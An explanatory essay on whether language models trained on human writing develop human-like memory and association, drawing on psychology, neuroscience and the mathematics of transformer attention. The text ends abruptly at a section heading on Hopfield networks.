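# Do AI systems trained on human data acquire human-like mechanisms of memory and association?

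## What the question asks, and how people and language models remember

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train these models on large amounts of human writing, then usually train them further to act as assistants. Some of the models' behavior resembles human associative memory, in which one thing brings to mind another that is similar, that appeared near it before, or that shares its mood. Psychologists have studied associative memory in experiments for more than a century. Researchers disagree about whether the resemblance extends beyond the models' output to the mechanisms that produce it.

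Suppose someone at dinner mentions a funeral, and a guest remembers the winter her father died. Someone else types the opening of a story about a funeral into a language model, and the model continues it with grief, rain and an empty house. In both cases, sad input leads to sad output. One explanation is that both the guest and the model perform nearest-neighbour retrieval. They would represent the incoming words as a point in a space of meanings, with feeling as one dimension, and return the closest stored item. A more mundane explanation for the model is that sad sentences tend to follow sad sentences in human writing, and the model has learned this pattern and doesn't look anything up.

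For the guest and the model to share a mechanism, the model would need stored content that the prompt can reach. Funerals and grief share a vocabulary as well as a mood, so the sad tone itself, and not just the words, would have to help select that content. The steps from cue to output would also have to correspond. People can make such associations in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a listener who is saddened by a piece of music because he once heard it in a time of affliction. He may recall those occasions in detail, or he may become tearful without knowing why. A model could resemble him in the second case but not the first.

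### Two meanings of human-like data

The case for expecting human-like memory in language models begins with their training on human data. "Human data" can mean what people produce, such as novels, letters and forum posts, or the kind of input people learn from, which for a small child is mostly sights, sounds, touch and the reactions of other people. Language models get a vast amount of what people produce but very little of the input people learn from.

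Kaj Sotala gives an example of how human and model memory differ in *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* (2025). A baby makes a gesture, a parent takes it as a request to be picked up, and after enough repetitions the baby comes to use it that way. These exchanges change the baby permanently. A model's weights are frozen while it is in use, so a conversation has no lasting effect on it, although later models may train on the transcript if it is published.

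Each meaning supports a different argument. If human data means output, the argument is that how people remember affects what they write. A diarist who moves from one loss to an earlier one leaves evidence of how her recall works, and a network that must predict her next sentence could do better by modelling the process that produced it. This requires enough such evidence to learn from, and a network that finds the process instead of a shortcut that predicts nearly as well. If human data means input, the argument is that two learners with the same experience and the same problem will reach the same solution. This requires the experiences to be alike. There is some overlap because people read, but children's memory works years before they can read. People who say that brains and models "learn from the same data" are relying on the input meaning, but the fact they usually offer in support,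 the volume of human text, concerns output.

Training on human writing can teach a model to talk about a faculty it doesn't have. Sotala recalls that LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, claimed to meditate, though it had no equivalent of the brain structures that people use for meditating. Sotala now leans towards thinking that newer models have internal states that do roughly the job their emotional vocabulary implies, but concedes that invention would often explain the same behaviour just as well.

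### Three levels at which two systems can be alike

Cognitive scientists commonly sort such claims into three levels of explanation, which the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 for information-processing systems. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to language models. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps. A child who adds two numbers on paper from right to left may be following the same algorithm as a cash register, even though the physical parts that carry it out are completely different.

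| Level | Claim of likeness | What it would mean in the funeral case |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Same behaviour | Both systems respond to sadness with sadness |
| Algorithmic | Same algorithm | Both compare the remark with stored items and return the closest, in tone as well as in subject |
| Implementation | Same physical implementation | The brain cells and the network units that do this work in corresponding ways |

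Matching behaviour is not quite a full match even at the computational level, because two systems can act alike while solving different problems. A language model is trained to predict text, while human memory presumably exists for something else.

The claims get stronger further down the table, and evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. Sotala gives an example from research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude Haiku added two numbers and got the same sum a person would. When researchers asked how it had done so, its answer described the carrying method taught in schools, but inspection of the network showed a quite different procedure.

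Psychologists have mostly inferred people's mental algorithms from reaction times and errors, because different algorithms fail in different ways under strain. Researchers can also look inside a neural network, but they have to interpret what they find. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that without such an interpretation, they can say only that the network's vectors are the representations and that running it is the algorithm. That is true of any such network, so it doesn't distinguish one from another. Ku and colleagues add that neural networks blur the boundary between algorithm and implementation, so some findings about a network's parts will belong to both levels.

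### Data, task and architecture

If a model's memory resembles human memory at any level, the resemblance may come from the training data, from the training task (predicting the next piece of text), or from the architecture, the layout that engineers fixed before training began.

Researchers have asked language models to rate how alike pairs of colours or musical tones are. The colour ratings reproduce the colour wheel found in human ratings, and the tone ratings reproduce the human tendency to hear notes an octave apart as especially similar. Ku and colleagues stress that these models had never directly experienced colour or sound. The models most plausibly learned these patterns from training data written by people who had.

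The training task can also make a model behave very unlike a person. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the right answer was 30, but only 17% when it was 29. Ku and colleagues attribute this to training on prediction, which favours probable text even where probability should be irrelevant. The training data also contributes, because 30 appears more often than 29 in ordinary writing.

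Architecture is the most likely source of a third similarity. Models that handle both images and text easily find a target with a distinctive feature, but when only a combination of features distinguishes the target, they do worse as the number of distractors grows. People show the same pattern. Ku and colleagues attribute it to interference, arguing that a system that processes many items at once and represents them with shared features will mix those features up. If they are right, a network trained without any human-made data should presumably show the effect too.

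A similarity between human and model memory directly supports the claim that human data produces human-like mechanisms only if the similarity comes from the data. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, compares and blends stored items because its designers built it to, and it would do so even if it were trained on weather records. Separating the causes of a similarity requires experiments that vary one cause while holding the others fixed.

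### How people remember

Psychologists describe remembering as an interaction between a cue and a trace. A trace is what an experience leaves in memory. On one common account, it is a collection of the experience's features as the person perceived them. A cue is anything that starts retrieval, such as a question, a smell or a passing remark. *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall* summarises the encoding-specificity principle, developed by Endel Tulving and colleagues, which holds that a cue works only to the extent that the information in it is also in the trace. *Engram neurons* distinguishes context-dependent memory, where the match involves external surroundings, from state-dependent memory, where it involves the person's internal condition. A closely related effect is mood-congruent memory, the tendency to recall material whose emotional tone matches one's present mood.

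*Mathematical modeling of human memory* describes MINERVA 2, a simulation that Douglas Hintzman proposed in 1984, in which a cue contacts every memory trace at once. Each trace responds according to its similarity to the cue, and memory returns the sum of the responses. This is associative retrieval, but it is not strictly nearest-neighbour retrieval, because the result is a blend of traces. A single very similar trace can dominate the blend, while many moderately similar ones produce something more like general knowledge.

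The standard taxonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, divides memory for facts and events into semantic and episodic memory. Semantic memory holds facts. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*, you may remember that Plato taught Aristotle, but you do not remember Plato teaching him. Episodic memory holds events you lived through, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it brings a sense of reliving them.

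The brain appears to divide memory in a related way. An influential view holds that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, specialises in episodes, while areas of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, store patterns common to many episodes. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, suggest that the hippocampus works like the index of a book, storing addresses that lead to content held elsewhere. They cite an experiment in which rats learned to expect a shock in one setting. A day later the rats froze only in that setting, but after a week they also froze in a different one. A brief return to the original setting made the fear specific again, except in rats with damage to the hippocampus. The result fits the index idea, but the hippocampus could still store some of the content itself.

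Much of the laboratory evidence on recall comes from free recall, in which people study a list of words and then report as many as they can in any order. *Neural Network Model of Memory Retrieval* notes that most people leave words out even with lists of five to ten, although long-term memory capacity is for practical purposes unlimited. The order of recall is informative because nobody prescribes it. Lohnas, Polyn and Kahana (2026), in *Specialized recall procedures*, report that people tested immediately tend to begin with one of the last words on the list, while people tested after a delay filled with another task tend to begin with one of the first. They then move between words that they studied close together in time, or that are alike in meaning or emotional tone. Many theories explain the moves between words studied close together by a slowly changing mental context, which becomes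 associated with each word during study and later serves as a cue.

Learning some words can also make others harder to recall. Proactive interference occurs when older material disturbs memory for newer material. Recall usually worsens from one list to the next in an experiment, but can recover sharply when the lists switch to a new category of word. In retroactive interference, newer material disturbs memory for older material. Gershman and colleagues hold that forgetting is mainly due to this general kind of interference, which keeps people from retrieving memories that are still stored. In one study they cite, people who had learned the locations of words could recall fewer locations after a delay, but placed the ones they did recall as precisely as before.

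They also cite Richard Shiffrin, who asked people to recall the list before the most recent one and found that the length of the most recent list made no difference. This suggested that new words were not pushing old ones out. Lohnas and colleagues report that the result holds when people perform a recall task between the two lists, but that when there is only a short pause, a longer second list does reduce recall of the earlier one. They attribute this to lost access to the right cues, so it doesn't imply that the earlier words were erased, but it does mean that Shiffrin's finding supports the retrieval view more narrowly than it first appears. Gershman and colleagues also rely on the lack of decisive evidence that memories vanish, which is weaker than evidence that they last.

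### How a transformer works, and where it keeps information

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The network then uses the final vector for the latest token to assign a probability to every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

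Attention is the operation that lets one token draw on others. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, converts how well they match into weights, and returns a mixture of the values that gives the best matches the most weight. A layer contains many attention heads, which do this in parallel, each computing queries, keys and values in its own way. In the funeral story, a head working on the word "she" might draw heavily on the earlier token that named the daughter.

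In pretraining, a language model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. Later training shapes the model into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people prefer, and can hide associations learned in pretraining. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 assigned words to "Julia" or "Ben". It often assigned "home" and "wedding" to Julia and "office" and "salary" to Ben, although it answered cautiously when asked directly whether women were poor managers. Similarly, an assistant that responds cheerfully to a sad prompt may still contain sad associations from pretraining.

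Information can sit in three places in such a system. The weights hold what the model learned in training and stay fixed during use. The context window is the text the model can attend to, including the user's words and its own. It holds more than the words, because the network can also use the keys and values it computed for earlier tokens, whether the software saves or recomputes them. An Anthropic experiment that Sotala describes shows that this can affect what a model says. Researchers inserted "bread" as Claude Opus 4.1's response to a sentence about a crooked painting, and when asked, the model normally called the response an accident. When they also added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity earlier in the text, it sometimes said that it had meant the word.

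An external store is a database or set of notes outside the network from which software retrieves passages. In *Memory in humans and deep language models*, Raccah, Chen and colleagues (2022) distinguish static stores, whose contents never change, from dynamic ones, which the system adds to as it reads. Neither kind corresponds exactly to a human category of memory. A static store, for example, resembles semantic memory if it holds an encyclopedia and episodic memory if it holds examples the model has processed before.

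The weights look most like semantic memory, since they mainly hold regularities from many texts, but that comparison is loose too. In work that Sotala cites, researchers trained a model on six datasets in turn and could then read the order of the datasets from its internal activity, so the weights had kept some record of when the model learned what. The funeral example therefore compares unlike things, because the guest retrieves one particular winter, while the model has only the opening of a story in its context window and must draw on its weights. A closer counterpart would be a long conversation in which a sad remark led the model back to a bereavement the user had described many pages earlier.

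Because the categories fit so loosely, Raccah and colleagues ask researchers to state a linking hypothesis, which is an explicit, measurable mapping, at the right level of analysis, from some part of the AI system to some part of human memory. They tested two with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Fifty people heard a 965-word story and then guessed each word from the few words before it. Fifty others made the same guesses without having heard the story, and the difference between the groups measured memory. How unlikely each word was under GPT-2's predictions accounted for about 17% of the variation in that difference. GPT-2's attention weights had an extremely weak relation to it in one of the layers tested and none in the others, though they might seem the obvious counterpart of human memory.

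## Theoretical arguments for and against convergence

The case for expecting language models to converge with the people whose writing they learn from has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human text carries traces of the mental processes that produced it.
2. A network that has to predict human text does better if it models those processes.
3. A hard problem has few efficient solutions, so systems that solve it well will solve it in similar ways.
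4. A network that predicts human text well will therefore come to resemble the people who wrote it, in its mechanisms as well as its behaviour.

Premises 1 and 2 concern data that people produce, but premise 3 doesn't mention human data. If premise 3 is true, any two systems that face the same hard problem should grow alike because of the task itself. So someone could reject the first two premises and still expect convergence. Someone could also accept both and doubt convergence, because a network might model human recall by a method that no person uses.

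### Forgetting curves in newspapers and e-mail

The best-measured match between human memory and human text is the forgetting curve, which plots how well people remember something against the time since they learned it. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, Anderson and Schooler (1991) explained the curve's shape through rational analysis, which asks what an ideal memory would do. A system with a huge number of memories can't keep all of them equally ready, so the more likely a memory is to be needed, the more available it should be. If C is the effort of considering a memory, G is the value of a successful retrieval, and p is the probability that the memory is needed now, the search should stop once C exceeds p times G. The system can't observe p directly, but it can estimate it from how often and how recently the memory has been useful.

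To see what a good estimate would look like, Anderson and Schooler needed a record of what people need to remember and when. They used two years of New York Times headlines, parents' speech to children, and the senders of nearly five years of Anderson's e-mail. Someone reading a headline about Qaddafi, for instance, has to recall who he is. For each item, they recorded when it appeared over 100 days (or 100 utterances, for speech) and checked whether it appeared again on the next day or utterance.

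A word that had appeared in headlines on 30 of the past 100 days had about a 30% chance of appearing the next day. In speech and e-mail, the chance was 0.76 and 0.9 times the past frequency, respectively, because new words and new correspondents kept arriving.

The odds that an item would reappear followed a power law. They were proportional to 1/Tᵇ, where T is the time since the item last appeared and b was 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for e-mail. For headlines, doubling the gap cut the odds by about 40%, whether from one day to two or from 30 days to 60. Under exponential decay, the odds would instead fall by the same fraction every day. Hermann Ebbinghaus's data on relearning nonsense syllables after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days also fit a power curve well and an exponential one badly.

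Ebbinghaus's curve is much flatter, with an exponent of about 0.13. The theory allows for this because it predicts a power function but not its exponent. For example, suppose that memory considers items from highest to lowest need odds, and that most items have very low odds, with the density of items at odds x proportional to 1/xᵏ. The time to recall an item with odds q then depends on how many items have higher odds, a number proportional to 1/qᵏ⁻¹. If q falls with delay as 1/Tᶜ, recall time grows as Tᶜ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, which is also a power function but has exponent c only when k is 2. Because the exponents can be chosen freely, the theory is easier to satisfy than the matching shapes might suggest.

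The spacing effect is a harder test. In an experiment Glenberg published in 1976, people who studied an item twice remembered it better on an early test if the two presentations had been close together, and on a late test if they had been far apart. Anderson and Schooler looked at headline words that had appeared exactly twice in 100 days and found the same reversal in the chance that a word would appear a third time. When a word had appeared twice within a short period and then not for a while, the news story behind it was usually over.

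A language model that predicts text with this structure should acquire a human-looking forgetting curve. In training, the penalty for each prediction depends on how much probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. The penalty is higher if the model gives old words too much probability and they don't appear, or lowers their probability too fast and they do. Averaged over many texts, the probability a good predictor gives to a word's return must therefore decline along the same power curve as the word's actual odds. By the same reasoning, the model should also show a human-looking advantage for frequent words and a spacing effect.

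The forgetting curve doesn't depend on how the network makes its predictions. A table that recorded each word's past appearances and applied a fitted formula would produce it too. Anderson and Schooler likewise note that their analysis of human memory doesn't commit them to a particular retrieval mechanism. So a forgetting curve in a model's predictions is good evidence that the model behaves like people, but very weak evidence that it uses a similar algorithm. Even the behaviour is only partly similar. A model that gives a word a low chance of returning may still copy it perfectly from thousands of tokens back when the context requires it, whereas a person who has forgotten a word often can't produce it on request.

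It is also unclear what produces the curve in the text. "Challenger" appeared often in headlines in 1986 because a space shuttle had exploded, and less often as newspapers turned to other events. Anderson and Schooler think an environment with this pattern shaped human memory, though they allow that the match could be accidental. But parents and headline writers may also repeat a word partly because it is still on their minds. Premise 1 requires that some of the pattern come from the writers' memories, and we can't tell from these records how much of it does.

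*Recency and Context*, a follow-up to the same research, extends the theory to associative retrieval by proposing that the odds of needing a memory also depend on how similar the current context is to those in which it was needed before. A funeral would make memories of earlier funerals easier to retrieve, because those memories have tended to be needed at funerals. The theory treats context and recency as independent influences, but four behavioural experiments gave results inconsistent with that assumption. The rational account therefore fits human recall from a cue less well than it fits simple forgetting.

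### Predicting a process without running it

Even if text carries traces of human recall, a network might predict them without recalling anything in a human way. But Hammond (2026) argues in *Time to take AI consciousness seriously* that a network trained on human text will, in the limit, move from memorising surface patterns to learning the function that generated them, which Hammond identifies with the brain's language networks. Hammond also asks whether predicting text that people wrote in guilt, anger or anxiety might lead a model to represent those states, and concedes that this may seem a stretch. A model would need at least such representations to have mood-congruent memory.

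Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a system can predict a state without being in it. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar. She doesn't have to get drunk to do this, and getting drunk would make her worse at it, because she might confuse what drunk Alice would say with what drunk Carol would say. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would steer her away from drunkenness. Training adjusts a network in much the same way, so it should select against internal states that make its predictions worse.

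People often predict one another by simulation. To guess how Alice will act when angry, you let some part of yourself be angry and see what you would do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only because all human brains share a basic structure, so one can serve as a template for another. A language model starts with no such template and has to predict a great variety of people. They add that efficient reasoning about an uncertain event usually involves tracking several possibilities, so it seldom looks like a detailed simulation of one of them.

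The actress argument is strongest against states that impair the whole predictor. Mood-congruent memory is narrower, because it only biases which memories come to mind. To predict which memory a diarist will write about next, a network has to give sad memories more probability when her mood is sad. If the network then writes the diary itself, the same computation selects which memories to include. While it writes as her, it has a process with the same effect as her biased recall, whether or not it feels anything. It may be retrieving nothing, since it can invent her past as it writes. If the actress argument is right, it does rule out the bias spreading into work where it would make the predictions worse.

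*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a good prediction reveals little about the method behind it. For example, a network trained only on the logs that computer programs print could predict the next line by working out which program wrote the log and running a model of that program. It could also memorise many logs and interpolate between them. The post considers interpolation more likely, though it allows that some early layers might build a model of the program and later layers might run a few steps of it. Even then, the network's computation would only loosely resemble the program's, just as a programmer can work through a Python program in her head and get the same output as the computer without translating each line into machine code and executing it.

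The post gives two explanations, other than a common mechanism, for why models often make mistakes that look human. One is that the model and an inattentive person may be about equally good at the task. The other is that many prediction problems have no clear right answer. In one example, a user sets a variable to 3, asks for its value, gets 4, and asks again. It's hard to say what should come next in this transcript, so a person and a model could give the same odd answer for unrelated reasons.

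A commenter whose earlier example had inspired this part of the post drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that GPT models do the same sort of thing as people making snap judgements. The commenter proposed a test using a complex but partly predictable sequence generated by a mechanical process. A person would hear the sequence as sound, an untrained transformer would receive it as tokens, and the experimenter would check whether the same parts of the continuation surprised both. Nobody wrote the sequence, so human data couldn't explain a match. The reply was that comparing errors would probably never settle the matter without investigating the mechanisms that produced them. That seems right for the algorithmic claim, but the test would still help show whether human-looking errors require human data.

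### How many solutions a hard problem has

The most general argument for premise 3 is the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins developed in 2024. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more alike any two solutions are likely to be. For example, far fewer networks could sort photographs into a thousand categories than could tell a circle from a square. The principle is close to a truism, since each new requirement can only rule solutions out. The substantive question is whether the remaining solutions are alike in the respects that interest us.

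*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) addresses convergence with theorems about layered networks. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, then applies a nonlinear function to each sum, for example by turning negative numbers into zero. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant shift converts one network's activity into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their individual units correspond, apart from rescaling.

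The first theorem links these two kinds of alignment. If two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, then every unit whose bend matters to the task in the earlier layer has a counterpart in the other network. Each such unit puts a kink in the next layer's activity at a particular place, and a linear map can't remove or move it. If the units didn't correspond before the bend, the layers after it therefore couldn't be weakly aligned. If any network must use at least m of a layer's d units to solve the task to a given accuracy, then at least a fraction m/d of the units must match. The number m measures the task's difficulty, so the theorem guarantees few matches when the task is easy.

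By a second theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at their final layer and have no redundant units, alignment "zippers" upstream, so that each earlier layer is strongly aligned as well. The exceptions occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

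The argument depends heavily on its conditions. Nobody has shown that brains are minimal in the required sense, although Yamins and Nayebi speculate that the need to save energy would have pushed evolution that way. They leave this question open, along with whether training might lead networks into the exceptional region of weights. More important here, the zippering theorem starts from two networks whose final layers already match. A language model's final layer gives a probability for every possible token. It is far from obvious which part of a remembering brain would correspond to this layer, or that the brain and the model are solving the same task at all. The better-known Platonic Representation Hypothesis does cover systems with different tasks in a common world, but Yamins and Nayebi expect much weaker alignment there and regard the evidence for it as mostly empirical.

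Some results limit what kind of likeness to expect. Huang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry a changing internal state from one moment to the next, on tasks of varying difficulty. Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more similar across training runs but their weights more different. So a hard task can constrain the algorithm a network learns without constraining the weights that implement it. For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi find that unit-level matching should hold within the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer, but not in the running total that passes between layers, where only weak alignment spreads. Studies of existing language models fit this loosely. Layers at the same relative depth tend to represent text in similar ways, but the model family, the training objective and later fine-tuning considerably affect how similar the representations are.

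Hammond argues for premise 3 from compression. On this view, learning means finding a compact description of the data, and only a few of the many possible descriptions compress it well. Networks biased towards simple solutions should therefore find similar ones. The brain is extremely efficient, so artificial networks with a similar enough training environment should arrive at brain-like solutions too.

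The argument for convergence requires that learning produce most of what the brain does, because a network can't rediscover through learning what evolution wired in. Hammond relies on the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who holds that more than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex and the hippocampus, exists to run algorithms that learn from scratch. Hammond adds that the human genome has only 3 billion base pairs, while an adult brain has some 100 trillion synapses. But in Hammond's account of Byrnes's view, genes still shape the learning algorithms and the architecture, and supply some control systems that work from birth. Two systems that both learn from scratch could therefore still use different learning rules.

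What counts as efficient also depends on a system's constraints. Neurons are slow and use scarce energy, and a person can't remember an hour of conversation word for word, while a transformer can attend to every token of it. Each might be close to the best solution under its own constraints, and the two solutions might have little in common. Hammond's argument therefore requires similar constraints as well as similar data.

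### Sharks, dolphins and well-read aliens

*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) proposed that language models can serve as model systems for human language, as mice do in medicine. *Are Language Models Models?* (Resnik, 2026) attacked Premise 3 directly, objecting that this use requires evidence of shared mechanism. Medical researchers established that mice share cancer pathways with people before using them to study tumours, and that ferrets share features of human lungs before using them to study influenza.

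Resnik gives two cases in which the same problem has different solutions. Sharks and dolphins both hunt prey in the sea, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. A computer can produce the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, either by building up from the start or by a procedure that repeatedly calls itself. These cases show that a shared task does not guarantee a shared mechanism. They are weaker evidence against contravariance, which is about hard tasks, because the Fibonacci sequence is easy to compute and there may be many ways to catch a fish.

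Resnik raises a more serious objection, about language itself. He holds that language is hard partly because it breaks down into very distinct subproblems, whereas recognising objects may be one problem with many competing constraints. If so, a system could be excellent overall while handling each part in its own way, because the difficulty of the whole would not force it to handle the parts in any particular way. The same objection may apply to memory, since recognising a face and recalling a list make quite different demands.

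Resnik then imagines two aliens, Abbot and Costello, who are the product of billions of years of evolution separate from ours. They come to Earth, spend a year absorbing nearly everything people have ever written, and become superb conversationalists. They also let scientists probe their brains freely. Resnik sees no reason to expect their internal mechanisms to correspond to ours. The contrary intuition, that whatever does something so human so well must be doing it in a human way, is what Resnik calls the "argument from amazingness".

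The LessWrong post reverses Resnik's story of an alien learner trained on human data. It describes aliens who train an ordinary transformer on their own civilisation's internet. The resulting model might think like the aliens or like a transformer trained on human text. If human data makes models human-like, alien data should make them alien-like. If the two transformers turned out much the same inside, the architecture or the prediction task would mostly determine their mechanisms. The post leaves the answer open, including the possibility that people, aliens and both models are all similar at some level.

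In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald accept Resnik's aliens as a good picture of the present situation, but reject the intuition that goes with them. They think the comparison with vision is sound and that psycholinguists have exaggerated how far language divides into subproblems. They cite evidence that people process sound, syntax and meaning together rather than in separate stages. As for the animals, they imagine dolphin scientists who study hunting and suddenly get sharks whose brains are easy to examine. The dolphins would learn what hunting requires, and whether the two animals' methods map onto each other at some level of abstraction.

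That is a good defence of studying language models, but it is a more modest claim than convergence. The dolphins can learn from the sharks whether or not their mechanisms match, and might learn most where they differ. Futrell and Mahowald say that the possibility of convergence doesn't show that it happens. They expect more of it than Resnik does because they think recent research on language models already shows parallels with the structures linguists describe. The thought experiments don't settle this disagreement, which is largely about evidence.

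### Similar functions instead of identical mechanisms

Kaj Sotala's change of mind suggests a weaker conclusion than the one in step 4. Sotala used to dismiss models' reports of feelings, partly because exact convergence seemed unlikely. Sotala reasoned that since fairly small differences between human brains already produce wide variation in experience, a very different kind of system was unlikely to arrive at the same experiences as people. Sotala still finds that implausible, but now leans towards accepting internal states that need to match human ones only in their general functional roles.

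In one of Sotala's cases, Claude is writing a romance with a user. It goes along with the build-up to a kiss, then declines to continue, explaining that it "got uncomfortable with the more detailed physical description". Something inside the model responded to the change in the scene and stopped the writing. Discomfort can play that role in a person, and the comparison is limited to that role.

Sotala also suggests that such states might arise less from predicting human text than from later training. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and Anthropic trains Claude to notice when someone has written out-of-character words as if Claude had said them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes changed direction when a conversation between two copies of it grew repetitive. Sotala guesses that training on long coding tasks caused this, because a programmer who keeps failing in the same way should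 try something else. Nobody has confirmed that guess, but it illustrates how a practical demand could produce a preference for variety without the model copying human boredom.

Human text may still supply the starting point for human-like mechanisms. Models picked up phrases such as "but wait" from people thinking aloud. Researchers found that forcing a model to continue with such a phrase when it was about to finish could make it recheck its work and catch mistakes. Training that rewards correct answers can then strengthen both the phrase and the rechecking, so that a phrase the model first imitated comes to serve a function. Memory could develop the same way. A model might learn to write "this reminds me of" from human essays, and later training might reward the phrase whenever it led the model back to a useful passage in its context window.

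On this account, human data and later training together produce states and habits that resemble human ones in function. A model might use its context window roughly as people use reminders, without having anything like a hippocampus or a slowly drifting mental context.

### Where the predictions differ

The arguments for and against convergence lead to different predictions about better models. If hard tasks have few solutions, models that predict text more accurately should become more like people internally. If models make human-like errors because their skill is close to ours, as the LessWrong post argues, the resemblance should fade once they surpass human performance. Each prediction has some evidence. Yamins and Nayebi point to studies in which networks that perform better also fit brain recordings better. Resnik cites Oh and Schuler, who found that word probabilities from larger transformers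 fit human reading times worse. Both could be right, since these studies measure different things. As models improve, their representations could become more like people's even as their expectations about particular words become less so.

The two sides also disagree about what models should find hard to learn. Researchers have built "impossible" languages, with rules that no known human language follows, and a learner with human biases might be expected to struggle with them. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, review the experiments and conclude that language models often learn such languages as easily as real ones, and that the ones they find harder are simply more complex or more random. Futrell and Mahowald dispute this reading of a 2024 study by Kallini and colleagues, which they co-authored, saying that every impossible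 variant in it was harder to learn than English. They also question whether people struggle with impossible languages, citing a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Until it is clearer what people find impossible to learn, the test is weak evidence for either side.

Yudkowsky and Soares's actress argument predicts that any bias towards sad memories will belong to the character a model is writing, and will disappear when the text calls for a different character or when the bias would reduce accuracy. Human moods, by contrast, can bias recall even when a person doesn't want them to. If a sad passage distorted a model's retrieval of unrelated facts, where sadness doesn't help predict the answer, that would be evidence against their argument.

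The rational analysis of memory suggests a similar test for forgetting. In ordinary text, a word that hasn't appeared for a long time is less likely to come up again. In a laboratory memory test, the experimenter may ask about every item equally often, but people still forget the older ones. A model that has only learned the statistics of text should lose its forgetting curve once the context shows that all the items are equally likely to come up. If the curve persisted and made the model less accurate, it would look more like a human limitation, though the transformer's architecture could also produce such a curve.

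## How closely the mathematics of attention matches models of human memory

Of all the parts of a transformer, attention looks most like a model of memory. The likeness lies in the equations, so we can say fairly exactly how far it goes. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives this formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables in which each row is one token's query, key or value. QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. Dividing the dot products by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from becoming extreme when keys have many entries. For each query, softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each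 result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then adds up the values in proportion to their weights.

For a single query q, the same calculation is:

wᵢ = exp(β q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β q·kⱼ)

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of item i, wᵢ is its weight, and β, which equals 1/√dₖ in a transformer, sets the sharpness. The ratio of two items' weights is e raised to the power of β times the difference in their scores. So all items count equally at β = 0, and as β grows, the highest-scoring item gets nearly all the weight. *Associative Memories in the Feature Space* (2024) therefore uses a softmax with a large β to retrieve a single stored item in one step.

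If the keys have equal length, the item with the highest score is the query's nearest neighbour. The squared distance between a query and a key is |q|² + |k|² − 2q·k. With keys of equal length, only the last term varies from key to key, so the key with the largest dot product is the closest.

### A worked example

Suppose a memory has two dimensions, travel and sadness, and holds three items, each with a key of length 1: a journey to a funeral at (0.6, 0.8), a beach holiday at (1, 0) and the death of a pet at (0, 1). A sad remark about travel is the query (0.6, 0.8). Its score with the funeral is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, and its scores with the beach and the pet are 0.6 and 0.8. At sharpness 10, the exponentials are about 22,026, 403 and 2,981, and dividing each by their total gives the weights in the second row below.

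| Cue | Sharpness | Journey to a funeral | Beach holiday | Death of a pet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral travel (1, 0) | 10 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Sad travel (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Sad travel (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Adding sadness to a remark about travel shifts retrieval from the beach to the funeral. Mood-congruent retrieval in attention would look like this, and it requires only a coordinate for sadness, not a feeling. At sharpness 1, the same cue retrieves a mixture. If each item's value equals its key, the output is (0.51, 0.65), fairly close to the plain average of all three items.

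The keys need to be of equal length because a longer key can outscore an exact match. If the key for the pet's death were (0, 2), its score with the sad cue would be 1.6, and at sharpness 10 it would get more than 99% of the weight, even though the cue exactly matches the funeral's key.

### Hopfield networks

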